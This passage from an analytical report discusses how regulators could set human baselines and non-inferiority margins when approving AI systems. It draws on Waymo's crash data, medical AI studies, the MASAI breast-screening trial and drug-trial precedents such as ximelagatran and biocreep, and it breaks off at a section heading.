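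The FAA itself doesn't rely on probabilities where circumstances vary too much. It exempts some equipment for evacuating aircraft from the usual analysis because evacuations can happen in so many ways that nobody can calculate the chance of a failure mattering. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. The circumstances of benefit claims probably vary more like those of evacuations than those of a hydraulic pump. A regulator could require a human to review every refusal and auditors to check a random sample of all decisions. These checks would also start to produce the failure records needed for a numerical ceiling.

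## Which human performance to measure against

All three views depend on measuring how well people do the job, since even fixed ceilings mostly come from past accident rates. But they don't specify which people to measure. An AI system can match the average worker and still do worse than the best expert, a team whose members check each other's work, or a professional who uses AI.

Take the AI system from the first worked example, which harms 2.2% of the people it deals with, and keep the margin at 0.5 percentage points. Assume that the trial is so large that chance hardly matters. The human harm rates are again invented:

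| Comparator | Harm rate | AI must stay below | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone who does the job | 2.0% | 2.5% | Passes |
| Typical expert | 1.8% | 2.3% | Passes |
| Best expert | 1.0% | 1.5% | Fails |
| Typical expert, with a colleague who catches a third of the mistakes | 1.2% | 1.7% | Fails |
| Typical expert who uses the AI system | 1.4% | 1.9% | Fails |

The average worker is a natural benchmark if AI would replace a whole workforce, because that is who people see now. The best expert is a suitable benchmark for few decisions, because hardly any patients would see that expert if the regulator did not approve the AI.

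The last two comparators are easier to overlook. If two radiologists normally read every scan, a developer that tests its system against one radiologist is using a weaker comparator than the service patients get. If a hospital could keep its professionals and give them the AI system, it needs to know whether the AI alone does as well as the professionals using it.

### How Waymo builds its baseline

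The robotaxi company Waymo has the most detailed human baseline of any company whose AI replaces human workers. Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.

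Human crash rates vary widely by location. By this method, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If Waymo used a single average for both cities, a fleet that drove mainly in Phoenix would look safer than it was.

The human and AI crash rates should also use the same unit. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Nationally, human drivers are involved in 1.9 crashes per million miles, which amount to 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

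The hardest problem is that people and companies report different crashes. Robotaxi companies must report crashes to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and until 2025 this included very minor contact. Human drivers often don't tell the police, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes. If the police hear about only 68% of them, the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded number (1/0.68). Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against Waymo.

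### What the comparison shows

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Compared with the human benchmarks, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, caused serious injury or set off an airbag. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76% to 98%).

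By March 2026 the total had passed 220 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer with any injury. The company has since added figures up to June 2026, which cover 271.3 million miles:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
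| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow. The human rate depends, for instance, on an estimated correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% rather than 82%.

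In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the reporting problem by removing minor crashes from the robotaxi total, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. The study comes from IIHS, a road safety institute funded by American insurers.

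On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they also had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. This agreement is reassuring because the two figures rely on quite different corrections. However, the IIHS researchers had to make subjective judgements, and they consider their method unsustainable as fleets grow.

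The results varied more between cities. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 4% more, but the sample was small. The San Francisco reduction may be small partly because IIHS compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, without giving more weight to the streets where robotaxis drive most.

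### Objections to Waymo's baseline

TechSpot repeats the objection that the average includes impaired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company sought a stricter benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver", because a comparison with drivers at their worst would be too easy. It still uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road as the benchmark when it tests how well its cars avoid collisions.

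The choice of human benchmark hardly matters for Waymo's serious crashes. Suppose impaired and distracted people cause half of all serious crashes while driving almost none of the miles. Without them, human drivers would have had about 29 serious crashes instead of 58, and Waymo's three would still be about 90% fewer. The choice matters more for cars that are only a little safer than average, such as those in the earlier example with 8 serious crashes per 100 million miles.

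Waymo has also compared itself with people who drive newer cars, which have better safety features. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than the newest ones.

A robotaxi most directly replaces a professional driver, who may be safer than average. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early automated cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers. Automated cars with a human supervisor crashed about as often as the Uber drivers, but less often than two research groups had estimated for human driving. They therefore looked either no safer than people or clearly safer, depending on the human benchmark. Waymo would like to compare its cars with taxi and ride-hail drivers, but says no public data cover those drivers' crashes and mileage well enough.

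Robotaxis also often have nobody inside who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among the crashes Jang compared for severity, somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only robotaxis with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap.

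Jang studied how severe crashes were rather than how often they happened, so the finding does not mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage disappears. If all of Waymo's crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, its injury crashes would rise by a little over half, and it would still have about 72% fewer than human drivers. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell just as much as injury crashes.

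Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on what the regulator wants to know. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so an estimate of total harm should include it. The injury rate for occupied cars is more useful to someone deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi.

Quartz reports that other critics object that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads, that the data include few severe crashes and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, The Argument's reply to such critics, cites the transport researcher Henry Liu as a sceptic who had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo does publish its mileage and crash lists for others to check, and the IIHS study is more independent, though it also relied on Waymo's mileage. The objection about where the cars drive is stronger, because the figures provide little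 evidence about snow or motorways. The cars have also still driven too few miles to support conclusions about deaths.

They also apply to only one company. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo's competitors don't publish the mileage that researchers need to calculate a crash rate. A regulator would therefore have to require those companies to disclose their mileage before holding them to any of the human baselines above.

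### Doctors, AI and doing nothing

In medicine, the choice of which human performance to compare against can more easily change the conclusion. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, doctors rated dozens of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much they would help or harm the patient. A model could cause harm by recommending a bad action or by omitting a necessary one, and omissions made up 77% of the severe errors.

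The first version of the study covered 31 models. The worst made at least one severely harmful error in 22% of cases, and the best in about 9%. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who did nothing but offer reassurance. That adviser would have caused severe harm in about 29% of cases, so every model did better than no advice.

The two weakest models made about 40 severe errors across the 100 cases, compared with 29 for doing nothing, but their errors were concentrated in fewer cases. A regulator would therefore judge these models worse than doing nothing if it counted errors, but better if it counted affected patients.

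Ten internal medicine doctors then answered 30 of the cases without AI. The best model scored 9.7 points higher than the doctors (95% interval 7.0 to 12.5) on a 0-to-100 safety score that gives severe harm more weight, while the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower than the doctors. The average model recommended all the necessary actions more often than the doctors did.

This comparison is fair to generalists who must manage alone, but the original doctors had asked a specialist. Although specialists helped write and rate the answers, no group of specialists took the test. A clinic that can't get specialist advice could reasonably use the result to choose a model. A hospital that wanted to replace its specialists' advice service would need to know how specialists score on the same questions.

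A later version of the study, from 2026, added a randomised experiment with 101 doctors. Each answered six cases:

- Two with ordinary reference sources but no AI
- Two with a chat assistant that ran GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's models
- Two with any resources they liked, including other AI products

Every doctor worked under all three conditions, in varying order, so differences between doctors affected the result less. An AI grader scored the 606 answers. Access to AI significantly improved the doctors' plans, so it is easier for a model to beat unaided doctors than doctors who use that model.

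Doctors with AI could have done better still. Many made little use of the assistant, and those who used it sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the assistant did. Training or better software could therefore raise the "doctor plus AI" standard, and a hospital that wanted to replace its doctors could lower it by giving them a poor interface, which would make the AI look better.

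### When the experts disagree

The comparisons so far depend on investigators being able to recognise a mistake. Seizures in newborns often have no visible signs, so experts look for them in recordings of brain activity. The experts don't always agree, and no independent test shows who is right.

Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing of Automated Neonatal Seizure Detection*, therefore test whether an AI system agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other. Their preferred test works as follows:

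1. Measure how well the experts agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.
2. Repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the data. The margin is the distance from the average result down to the 2.5th percentile.
3. Replace each expert in turn with the AI and calculate the average change in agreement, again over many resamples.
4. Pass the AI if the 5th percentile of that change is no worse than the margin.

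The researchers applied this to a seizure detector from 2019, using recordings from 79 babies that three experts had marked. The margin was a fall of 0.077 in agreement, but the 5th percentile for the AI was a fall of 0.176, so the detector failed. It passed a different test, which requires only that the confidence interval for agreement among the experts overlaps the one for the AI's agreement with their majority view. The detector had also met a third criterion for non-inferiority in an earlier study.

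The margin comes from the variation in the experts' agreement, so less consistent experts may make the test easier to pass. Suppose the experts' average agreement is 0.77 and the 2.5th percentile is 0.70, which gives a margin of 0.07. An AI whose lower limit is a fall in agreement of 0.10 fails. If another panel's average agreement is 0.65 and its 2.5th percentile is 0.50, the margin is 0.15, and an AI with the same lower limit passes. The AI is also held to a lower standard, because the second panel's average agreement is lower.

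The margin can also widen when there are fewer recordings, because small samples vary more. Fewer recordings also make the AI's own result less certain, which at least partly offsets the wider margin. Still, widening the margin seems to conflict with the principle that a small study should disadvantage whoever wants to introduce the new option.

A reasonable defence of this approach is that when experts disagree and nobody can say who is right, replacing one expert with another would also change some decisions, so it seems unfair to demand more consistency from a machine. But wide disagreement may mean that some experts are bad at the task. A regulator could reduce this risk by checking the experts' competence first and by basing the margin on how many minutes of missed seizure would be acceptable, rather than on how much the panel disagrees.

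Kljajic and colleagues also tried nine versions of such tests on simulated experts and simulated inaccurate raters. Nearly everyone passed when raters had to match at least one panel member, but too many experts failed when they had to match every member. The version based on average agreement best distinguished the two groups. This supports using the typical expert as the comparator rather than the weakest or the best, although real raters' mistakes may be harder to detect than simulated ones.

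### Human performance changes

Even a well-chosen baseline can go out of date, so using one again relies on the constancy assumption. The assumption is harder to justify here because the AI itself may change how well people perform.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

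The study was observational, so differences between the patients or changes in workload might explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, though, a trial run after the fall would favour the AI. Suppose an AI system working alone would find adenomas in 25% of patients, and the regulator allows a loss of 2 percentage points. The system would fail against the doctors' earlier performance, which was 3.4 points better, but pass against their later performance, which was 2.6 points worse.

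A regulator could guard against this by keeping the earlier measurement, or by measuring doctors who have not worked with AI. But old measurements may no longer apply, and such doctors may soon be hard to find. The baseline can also rise, as when people buy cars that brake automatically or doctors learn to use an AI assistant properly.

People may also perform differently because they are taking part in a study. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine radiologists to do laboratory readings of mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others. The radiologists had done better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. An AI system that matched their laboratory results might therefore have done worse than they did in the clinic.

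The NOHARM doctors may have been at a similar disadvantage. They wrote a plan from a short description, whereas in practice they could have examined the patient's records. Wu and colleagues also suspect that some left out counselling and follow-up because they didn't see these as part of their job. Other studies could overstate how well doctors perform in practice, since a volunteer with a quiet room and plenty of time may make fewer mistakes than a tired doctor at the end of a shift.

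### Recording and choosing a baseline

Anyone who uses a human baseline to approve an AI system should be able to find out:

- Who the people were, how experienced they were and how the investigators chose them
- Whether they worked alone, and what tools and time they had
- Whether they faced the same cases or roads as the AI
- How the investigators learned of mistakes on each side, and what they did about unreported ones
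- When they took the measurements, and whether the people had already worked with AI
- How much individuals differed, as well as the average

Knowing what a baseline measures doesn't settle whether it is the right one. A good starting point is to ask what people would get if the regulator refused the AI. For a hospital, the right baseline is two radiologists if it would otherwise keep both, or one radiologist assisted by the AI if it would otherwise use that pair. Supporters of the careful and competent standard will not always accept this approach, because the alternative to a robotaxi is sometimes a drunk driver, who falls below that standard.

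More evidence can make the disagreement matter less. If an AI system beats every plausible comparator, as Waymo's cars probably do for serious injuries on the city streets where they operate, people can accept the result without agreeing on which comparator is right. Otherwise, researchers could collect the missing comparisons, such as specialists' answers to the NOHARM cases or the mileage of sober drivers. If the verdict still depends on the comparator, the regulator has to decide what people are entitled to expect. It should choose the comparator before the trial, as it does the margin, because a developer who can choose afterwards will often find some group of people that its system matches.

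## How much extra harm a margin lets through

Once a regulator has chosen a comparator, it has to decide how much worse an AI system may be. This margin is easier to judge as a number of people than as a percentage. MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in a breast-screening programme, allowed 20% more of one kind of harm, or about 35 more women affected in every 100,000.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

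Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this double reading with AI-supported reading in 105,915 women. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to check.

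The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. With double reading, there were 1.76 per 1,000 women, so a 20% margin allowed up to 2.11. In a country that screens a million women a year, the difference of 0.35 per 1,000 would be up to 350 more interval cancers from each year's screening.

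The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed the 1.20 margin. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group (group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). Two more in the AI group would have raised the upper end of the interval to about 1.21.

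Despite its 100,000 participants, the trial was small for such a tight margin because interval cancers are rare. By the formula used earlier for diabetes drugs, a trial of a system exactly as good as double reading would need about 1,260 interval cancers, and so roughly 700,000 women, to have a 90% chance of meeting a limit of 1.20. With the 175 interval cancers in MASAI, such a system would have had less than a one-in-four chance of passing. AI-supported reading passed because its group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

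The trial's abstract states the 20% margin without giving a reason for it. Justifying the margin would mean explaining why it is acceptable for screening to miss cancer in 35 more women per 100,000. The obvious justification would be the programme's gains. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and screening found 29% more cancers. Regulators can weigh such gains now that the investigators have measured them.

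In MASAI, the AI mostly replaced the second radiologist. At least one radiologist still read every scan, and a 44% cut in readings implies that about one scan in eight had two readers. So the trial also doesn't show that AI can read mammograms alone.

### When harm is rarer than planned

MASAI's margin was a ratio, so it would have allowed fewer extra interval cancers if they had been rarer than expected. An absolute margin stays the same when the outcome is rarer than expected, so it allows a larger relative increase.

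This happens often in trials of coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open. *Consequences of Inaccurate Assumptions in Coronary Stent Noninferiority Trials* (Simonato, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 58 trials with 106,989 patients. All but three used absolute margins. The trial investigators had typically overestimated the rate of heart attacks and other events in the comparison group, by a median of 28%.

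If investigators expect 10% of patients with the old stent to have an event, a margin of 4.7 percentage points allows 47% more events with the new one. If only 7.8% do, the same margin allows 60% more. In the actual trials, the median relative margin loosened similarly, from 47% to 62%. Simonato and colleagues retested 50 comparisons that had passed with an absolute margin, using the relative margin implied by each trial's original plan, and 17 (34%) failed.

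Sometimes a margin is so loose that it is almost useless. *Biodegradable-Polymer or Durable-Polymer Stents in Patients at High Bleeding Risk* acknowledges that its new stent could have passed with up to 75% more events than the old one. The two stents had similar event rates, so the loose margin did no harm in this case.

The overestimates may be honest, since heart care keeps improving and event rates from older trials are then too high. But a high assumed rate also helps investigators, because it makes a wide absolute margin look modest, and a trial with a wide margin needs fewer patients. The evidence for a general bias is weaker outside stent trials. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of prominent cardiology trials, found overestimates for 62% of outcomes with an absolute margin, compared with the roughly 50% expected from unbiased guesses.

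The best-known case is the blood thinner ximelagatran, which investigators compared with warfarin in the trial described earlier. They expected 3.1% of patients on warfarin to have a stroke or a similar clot each year, and set a margin of 2 percentage points. The margin therefore allowed a rate of up to 5.1% on ximelagatran, 65% higher than the rate expected on warfarin.

In the double-blind trial, the rate of strokes and clots on warfarin was only 1.16%, so the margin allowed a rate of 3.16%, nearly three times as high. If warfarin still worked as well as it had in the old placebo trials, untreated patients would have had a rate of about 3.2%, so a drug that did practically nothing could have been within the margin.

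Ximelagatran's rate was 1.61%, 0.45 points higher than warfarin's. The interval for the difference ran from −0.13 to 1.03, well inside 2 points, and *Ximelagatran vs warfarin for stroke prevention in patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation* (2005) concludes that the results "establish the efficacy" of the drug. As a ratio, however, the upper end of the interval was 2.12, well above even the 1.65 implied by the original plan. A second trial, in which patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, was more favourable to ximelagatran, with rates of 1.64% on ximelagatran and 2.29% on warfarin.

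Public Citizen, an American consumer group that opposed approval, quotes an FDA medical officer in its *Testimony on Ximelagatran (Exanta)* who called the margin "too liberal" and wrote that the agency had never agreed to it. The FDA rejected the drug. Kaul, Diamond and Weintraub (2005), in *Trials and Tribulations of Non-Inferiority*, list both the generous margin and liver damage in patients among the reasons, so the margin may not have been decisive.

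The table converts ximelagatran's margin and three others from this report into numbers of people. The final column shows the extra harm that the trial could not rule out, based on the upper end of the interval.

| Study | Harm | Usual rate per 100,000 people | Extra harm allowed per 100,000 | Increase allowed | Extra harm not ruled out per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported breast screening | Interval cancer | 176 | 35 | 20% | 32 |
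| Longer shifts for trainee doctors | Death within 30 days | 12,200 | 1,000 | 8% | 930 |
| Abortions by nurses and midwives | Complication, usually minor | 900 | 2,000 | 220% | 1,290 |
| Ximelagatran | Stroke or similar clot within a year | 1,160 | 2,000 | 170% | 1,030 |

The margin for longer shifts is the smallest of the four as a percentage increase, yet it allowed 1,000 more deaths per 100,000 patients. When a harm is common, even a small relative margin can allow many more cases, just as a small absolute margin can allow a large percentage increase when the harm is rare. A regulator could set both and require an AI system to meet the stricter one. For example, if it expected professionals to harm 2.0% of people, it could limit the extra harm to 0.5 percentage points and to a 25% increase, either of which would let the AI harm up to 2.5%. If professionals in the trial harmed only 0.8%,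 the absolute margin would allow 1.3% but the relative margin would allow only 1.0%, so the AI would have to meet the relative one.

This protection matters for AI because trials often enroll easier cases than a service normally sees. A developer that excludes complicated patients will find less harm in both groups, which makes an absolute margin easier to meet.

### Margins set by custom or by budget

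In 1992 the FDA issued advice on antibiotics that included a sliding scale of margins. The margin depended on how many patients the better of the two drugs cured in the trial:

| Cure rate of the better drug | Margin |
|---|---|
| Above 90% | 10 points |
| 80% to 89% | 15 points |
| 70% to 79% | 20 points |

Most companies that submitted comparative antibiotic trials to the FDA in the following years used this scale. It was convenient, but it allowed a large increase in failed treatments. If the old drug cured 91% of patients and failed in 9%, the new drug could fail in up to 19%.

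The scale also made the margin depend on the results. If the better drug happened to cure 89% of patients instead of 91%, the margin for the other drug grew by 5 points. Statisticians showed that this made an inferior drug considerably more likely to pass. European regulators used a 10-point margin throughout, but said that cure rates above 90% might require a smaller one.

The FDA dropped the scale in 2001. At a meeting the next year, its advisers agreed that infections differed too much for a single rule. For some common infections, such as sinusitis and middle ear infections, the historical data probably can't support any margin, because they don't reliably show how much antibiotics help. A scale based only on cure rates would not reveal this, since many patients recover without treatment.

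The FDA accepts reusing an old margin when the trials behind it are also relevant to the new trial. The danger is that people copy the number and forget the evidence. They could easily fall into this habit for AI with margins of half a percentage point or 20%.

Margins have varied more in cancer trials. *A systematic review of noninferiority margins in oncology clinical trials* covers 285 trials, of which 192 set the margin as a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients on each treatment die, relapse or get worse. Those margins ranged from 1.05 to 2.05, with a median of 1.29. If 30 in 100 patients on the old treatment relapse within five years, a margin of 1.05 allows about one more relapse, 1.29 about seven more and 2.05 about 22 more.

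Investigators justified the margin as statistically appropriate or feasible in 8.8% of the 285 trials and gave no reason in 12.3%. The median margin was 1.25 in trials with more than 1,000 patients and 1.30 in smaller ones. This difference may have an innocent explanation, such as bigger budgets for trials of the most serious outcomes, but it would also be expected if investigators first worked out how many patients they could afford and then chose a margin to fit.

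An AI developer has the same incentive. Halving a margin requires about four times as many cases, so a developer that can afford 5,000 cases will tend to favor a margin that 5,000 cases are enough to test. If the regulator publishes the margin along with how many extra people could be harmed under it, others can at least judge whether the margin is reasonable.

### When small losses add up

Even a well-chosen margin can allow a lot of harm if regulators apply it repeatedly. If each new option is slightly worse than the last and then becomes the comparator for the next, quality gradually declines, a problem called biocreep.

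A relative margin of 20% allows each replacement to cause up to 20% more harm than what it replaced. Four successive replacements that each used the full margin would multiply harm by 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or 2.07. If the original professionals harmed 2.0% of people, the fourth system would harm 4.1%, although no single step exceeded the margin.

That sequence is very unlikely in well-run trials, because a system that is worse by the whole margin passes only 2.5% of the time. The chance of four passing in a row is 0.025⁴, or about one in 2.6 million.

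Smaller losses are more of a problem. The table assumes large trials, with 5,000 people harmed across the two groups. At a harm rate of 2%, that means roughly 125,000 cases per group.

| True increase in harm at each step | Chance of passing one trial | Chance of passing four in a row | Total increase after four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 99% | 22% |
| 10% | 87% | 57% | 46% |
| 15% | 32% | 1% | 75% |
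| 20% | 2.5% | 0.00004% | 107% |

A large trial reliably rejects systems whose losses exceed the margin and almost as reliably passes those whose losses are well inside it. In a smaller trial, with only 1,260 people harmed, the chance that four successive 10% losses would all pass would fall from 57% to about 1%, but a system as good as its comparator would also fail one trial in ten.

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of 11 drug trials. The first drug beat a placebo. Each later drug had to preserve half the effect of the drug it was compared with, and became the new comparator if it appeared to be better. The paper repeated each simulation 1,000 times and counted how often a nearly useless drug won approval.

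When each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial, this happened in at most 6% of the series, and in most settings in fewer than 1%. When fewer and fewer patients could benefit from this type of drug, the figure rose to as much as 16%. In larger trials, with five times as many events, the worst figure was still 10%. The figure rose most when new drugs tended to be slightly worse than the current comparator. In one setting it rose from zero to 23%, and a drug worse than a placebo was approved in 13% of the series.

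These results are reassuring about well-run trials of drugs that work consistently, but the researchers counted only drugs that had lost almost all their benefit. A regulator of AI would worry about much smaller losses, because a system that causes 40% more harm than the professionals did is a bad replacement even if it is far better than nothing.

How often creep occurs also depends on the quality of the treatments developers submit. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) reports simulations based on the margins and sizes of 174 real trials. If 69% of new treatments were worse than the old ones, a treatment that passed the median trial had a 56% chance of being worse. If half were worse, the average chance was 36%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, but in both cases the trials removed only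 some of the inferior treatments.

Badly run trials make creep easier. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The same switching could happen in a trial of AI if doctors in the human group quietly consulted a chatbot.

Developers can also keep testing new versions until one passes. If a company tested 40 versions that were all worse by the full margin, it could expect one to pass. Few drug companies could afford 40 trials, but an AI developer can produce 40 versions cheaply and test them all on stored cases. The regulator therefore needs to know how many versions failed.

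### New versions of the same system

A regulator has to decide what to compare updates with, whatever procedure it uses to approve them. The previous version is the easiest choice, because a developer can run both versions on the same cases without recruiting any professionals. But if each version only has to be non-inferior to the one before, small declines can add up over successive updates, which is known as biocreep.

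Most updates are meant to improve a system, so a steady decline is not inevitable. The risk is greatest when a developer updates for another reason, such as to replace a model with one that is cheaper to run but makes slightly more mistakes.

An update can also improve one result and leave another unchanged. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography system; MASAI used version 1.7. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the main outcome in MASAI, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. This suggests the update did no harm, but the study used old scans and can't show how radiologists would perform with the new scores.

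The remedy for biocreep is to compare every version with the original comparator. If professionals harmed 2.0% of people and the margin is 20%, no version may exceed 2.4%. Version 1, at 2.2%, is within this limit. Version 2, at 2.42%, exceeds it, even though it is only 10% worse than version 1. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, similarly recommends that investigators base margins at least partly on the placebo trials of the original comparator, rather than only on a later comparison between two drugs.

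The professionals' original results may be out of date by then, but a developer can keep version 1 unchanged and run it on current cases. The regulator can then compare version 5 with version 1 on those cases, and rely on version 1's original trial for the comparison with professionals.

This leaves little room for further losses if the original trial passed narrowly. In MASAI, the data were compatible with up to 18% more interval cancers with AI than with double reading. If a regulator starts from that cautious figure, a new version may add less than 2% (1.20/1.18 ≈ 1.017) before the total exceeds the margin. A developer would have to show that its update was better than the old version, or run another trial against radiologists.

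There also has to be an original trial. Axelsson warns that comparing two new treatments adds little if neither has much evidence behind it. The same would be true of comparing two versions of an AI system that nobody had tested against professionals.

Keeping only the original comparator would create a different gap. If professionals harmed 2.0% of people and version 1 harmed 1.0%, an update that harmed 2.3% would still pass, even though it would more than double the risk of harm from version 1. A regulator can close this gap by also requiring each update to be non-inferior to the current version.

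### How each view would set the margin

People who want AI to match the present service can accept a margin like MASAI's if they think the benefits are worth it. On the net-benefit version of this view, the margin would depend on how many more people the service could reach. Ordinary double reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened, so screening another 7,000 women would find about 35, as many as the extra interval cancers the margin allowed per 100,000. The comparison is rough, because finding one woman's cancer at screening doesn't cancel out missing another's. The gain also depends on what hospitals do with the time they save. In AJMC (2026), Gommers suggests that radiologists could use it for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times but wouldn't necessarily lead to more screening.

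Supporters of the careful and competent standard would need a much smaller margin. If screening by careful radiologists resulted in 150 interval cancers per 100,000 women, a 20% margin would allow 180. That is more than the 176 that ordinary double reading produced in MASAI, so the higher standard would achieve nothing. A 5% margin would allow about 158, but to give a system as good as the careful radiologists a 90% chance of passing, a trial would need about 17,600 interval cancers, which would take nearly 12 million women. A regulator that chose this standard and margin would probably have to test the system on stored scans with known cancers, much as Britain plans to judge self-driving cars partly by how they behave in tests.

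A fixed ceiling requires no margin. AI-supported reading in MASAI would have passed a ceiling of 200 interval cancers per 100,000 women, since its 95% interval ran from 123 to 192. The interval for two radiologists without AI ran from 142 to 215, so they would have failed, and the regulator would have to ask for more evidence that the existing service was safe enough.

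## Whether a comparison could have detected a difference

A margin protects people only if the trial could have detected a loss larger than the margin. Schumi and Wittes observe that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". In their example, the investigators mean to give one group the new drug and the other the old one, but the randomisation goes wrong, and in each group half the patients get the new drug and half get the old one.

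If the same thing happened in a trial of an AI system that harms 4.0% of people, when professionals harm 2.0%, about 3.0% would come to harm in both groups. With 20,000 cases per group and a margin of half a percentage point, the AI would have about an 83% chance of passing despite doubling the harm. If the AI instead halved the harm and the developer wanted to show that it was safer than professionals, the same mistake would hide the improvement, and the trial would almost certainly fail. Developers therefore have a strong reason to run a careful trial when they need to show superiority, but may gain from a careless one when they need to show only non-inferiority.

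Testing too few cases usually makes a trial harder to pass, but mistakes that make the two groups look more alike are dangerous because they can make it easier. The European Medicines Agency notes that such mistakes can count against a new drug that is truly better, but it expects companies to choose their methods for the case where the new drug is worse. For example, it discourages filling in missing results for both groups from the same distribution, because this makes a worse drug look closer to the old one.

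### How drug companies show assay sensitivity

In its draft guideline, the agency asks companies to plan in advance how they will show that a trial had assay sensitivity. The most direct way is to include a placebo group alongside the groups taking the new and old drugs. The old drug should then beat the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. If it doesn't, the trial may be unable to separate a good drug from a bad one, and finding that the new drug performs similarly to the old one means little. The agency thinks a placebo group might be justified when an illness is brief or progresses slowly, so that a limited period without treatment does no lasting harm.

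Without a placebo group, the company has to compare the new trial with earlier trials of the old drug. It should check whether the old drug performed as it did before, whether the patients were similar, and whether a similar share of them stopped treatment, broke the protocol or had missing results. Differences matter most when the new drug only just passed.

An AI trial can rarely leave patients without a professional. But if investigators test the AI and the professionals on stored cases, they can add a third, deliberately poor option without harming anyone.

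### Cases that can't reveal a difference

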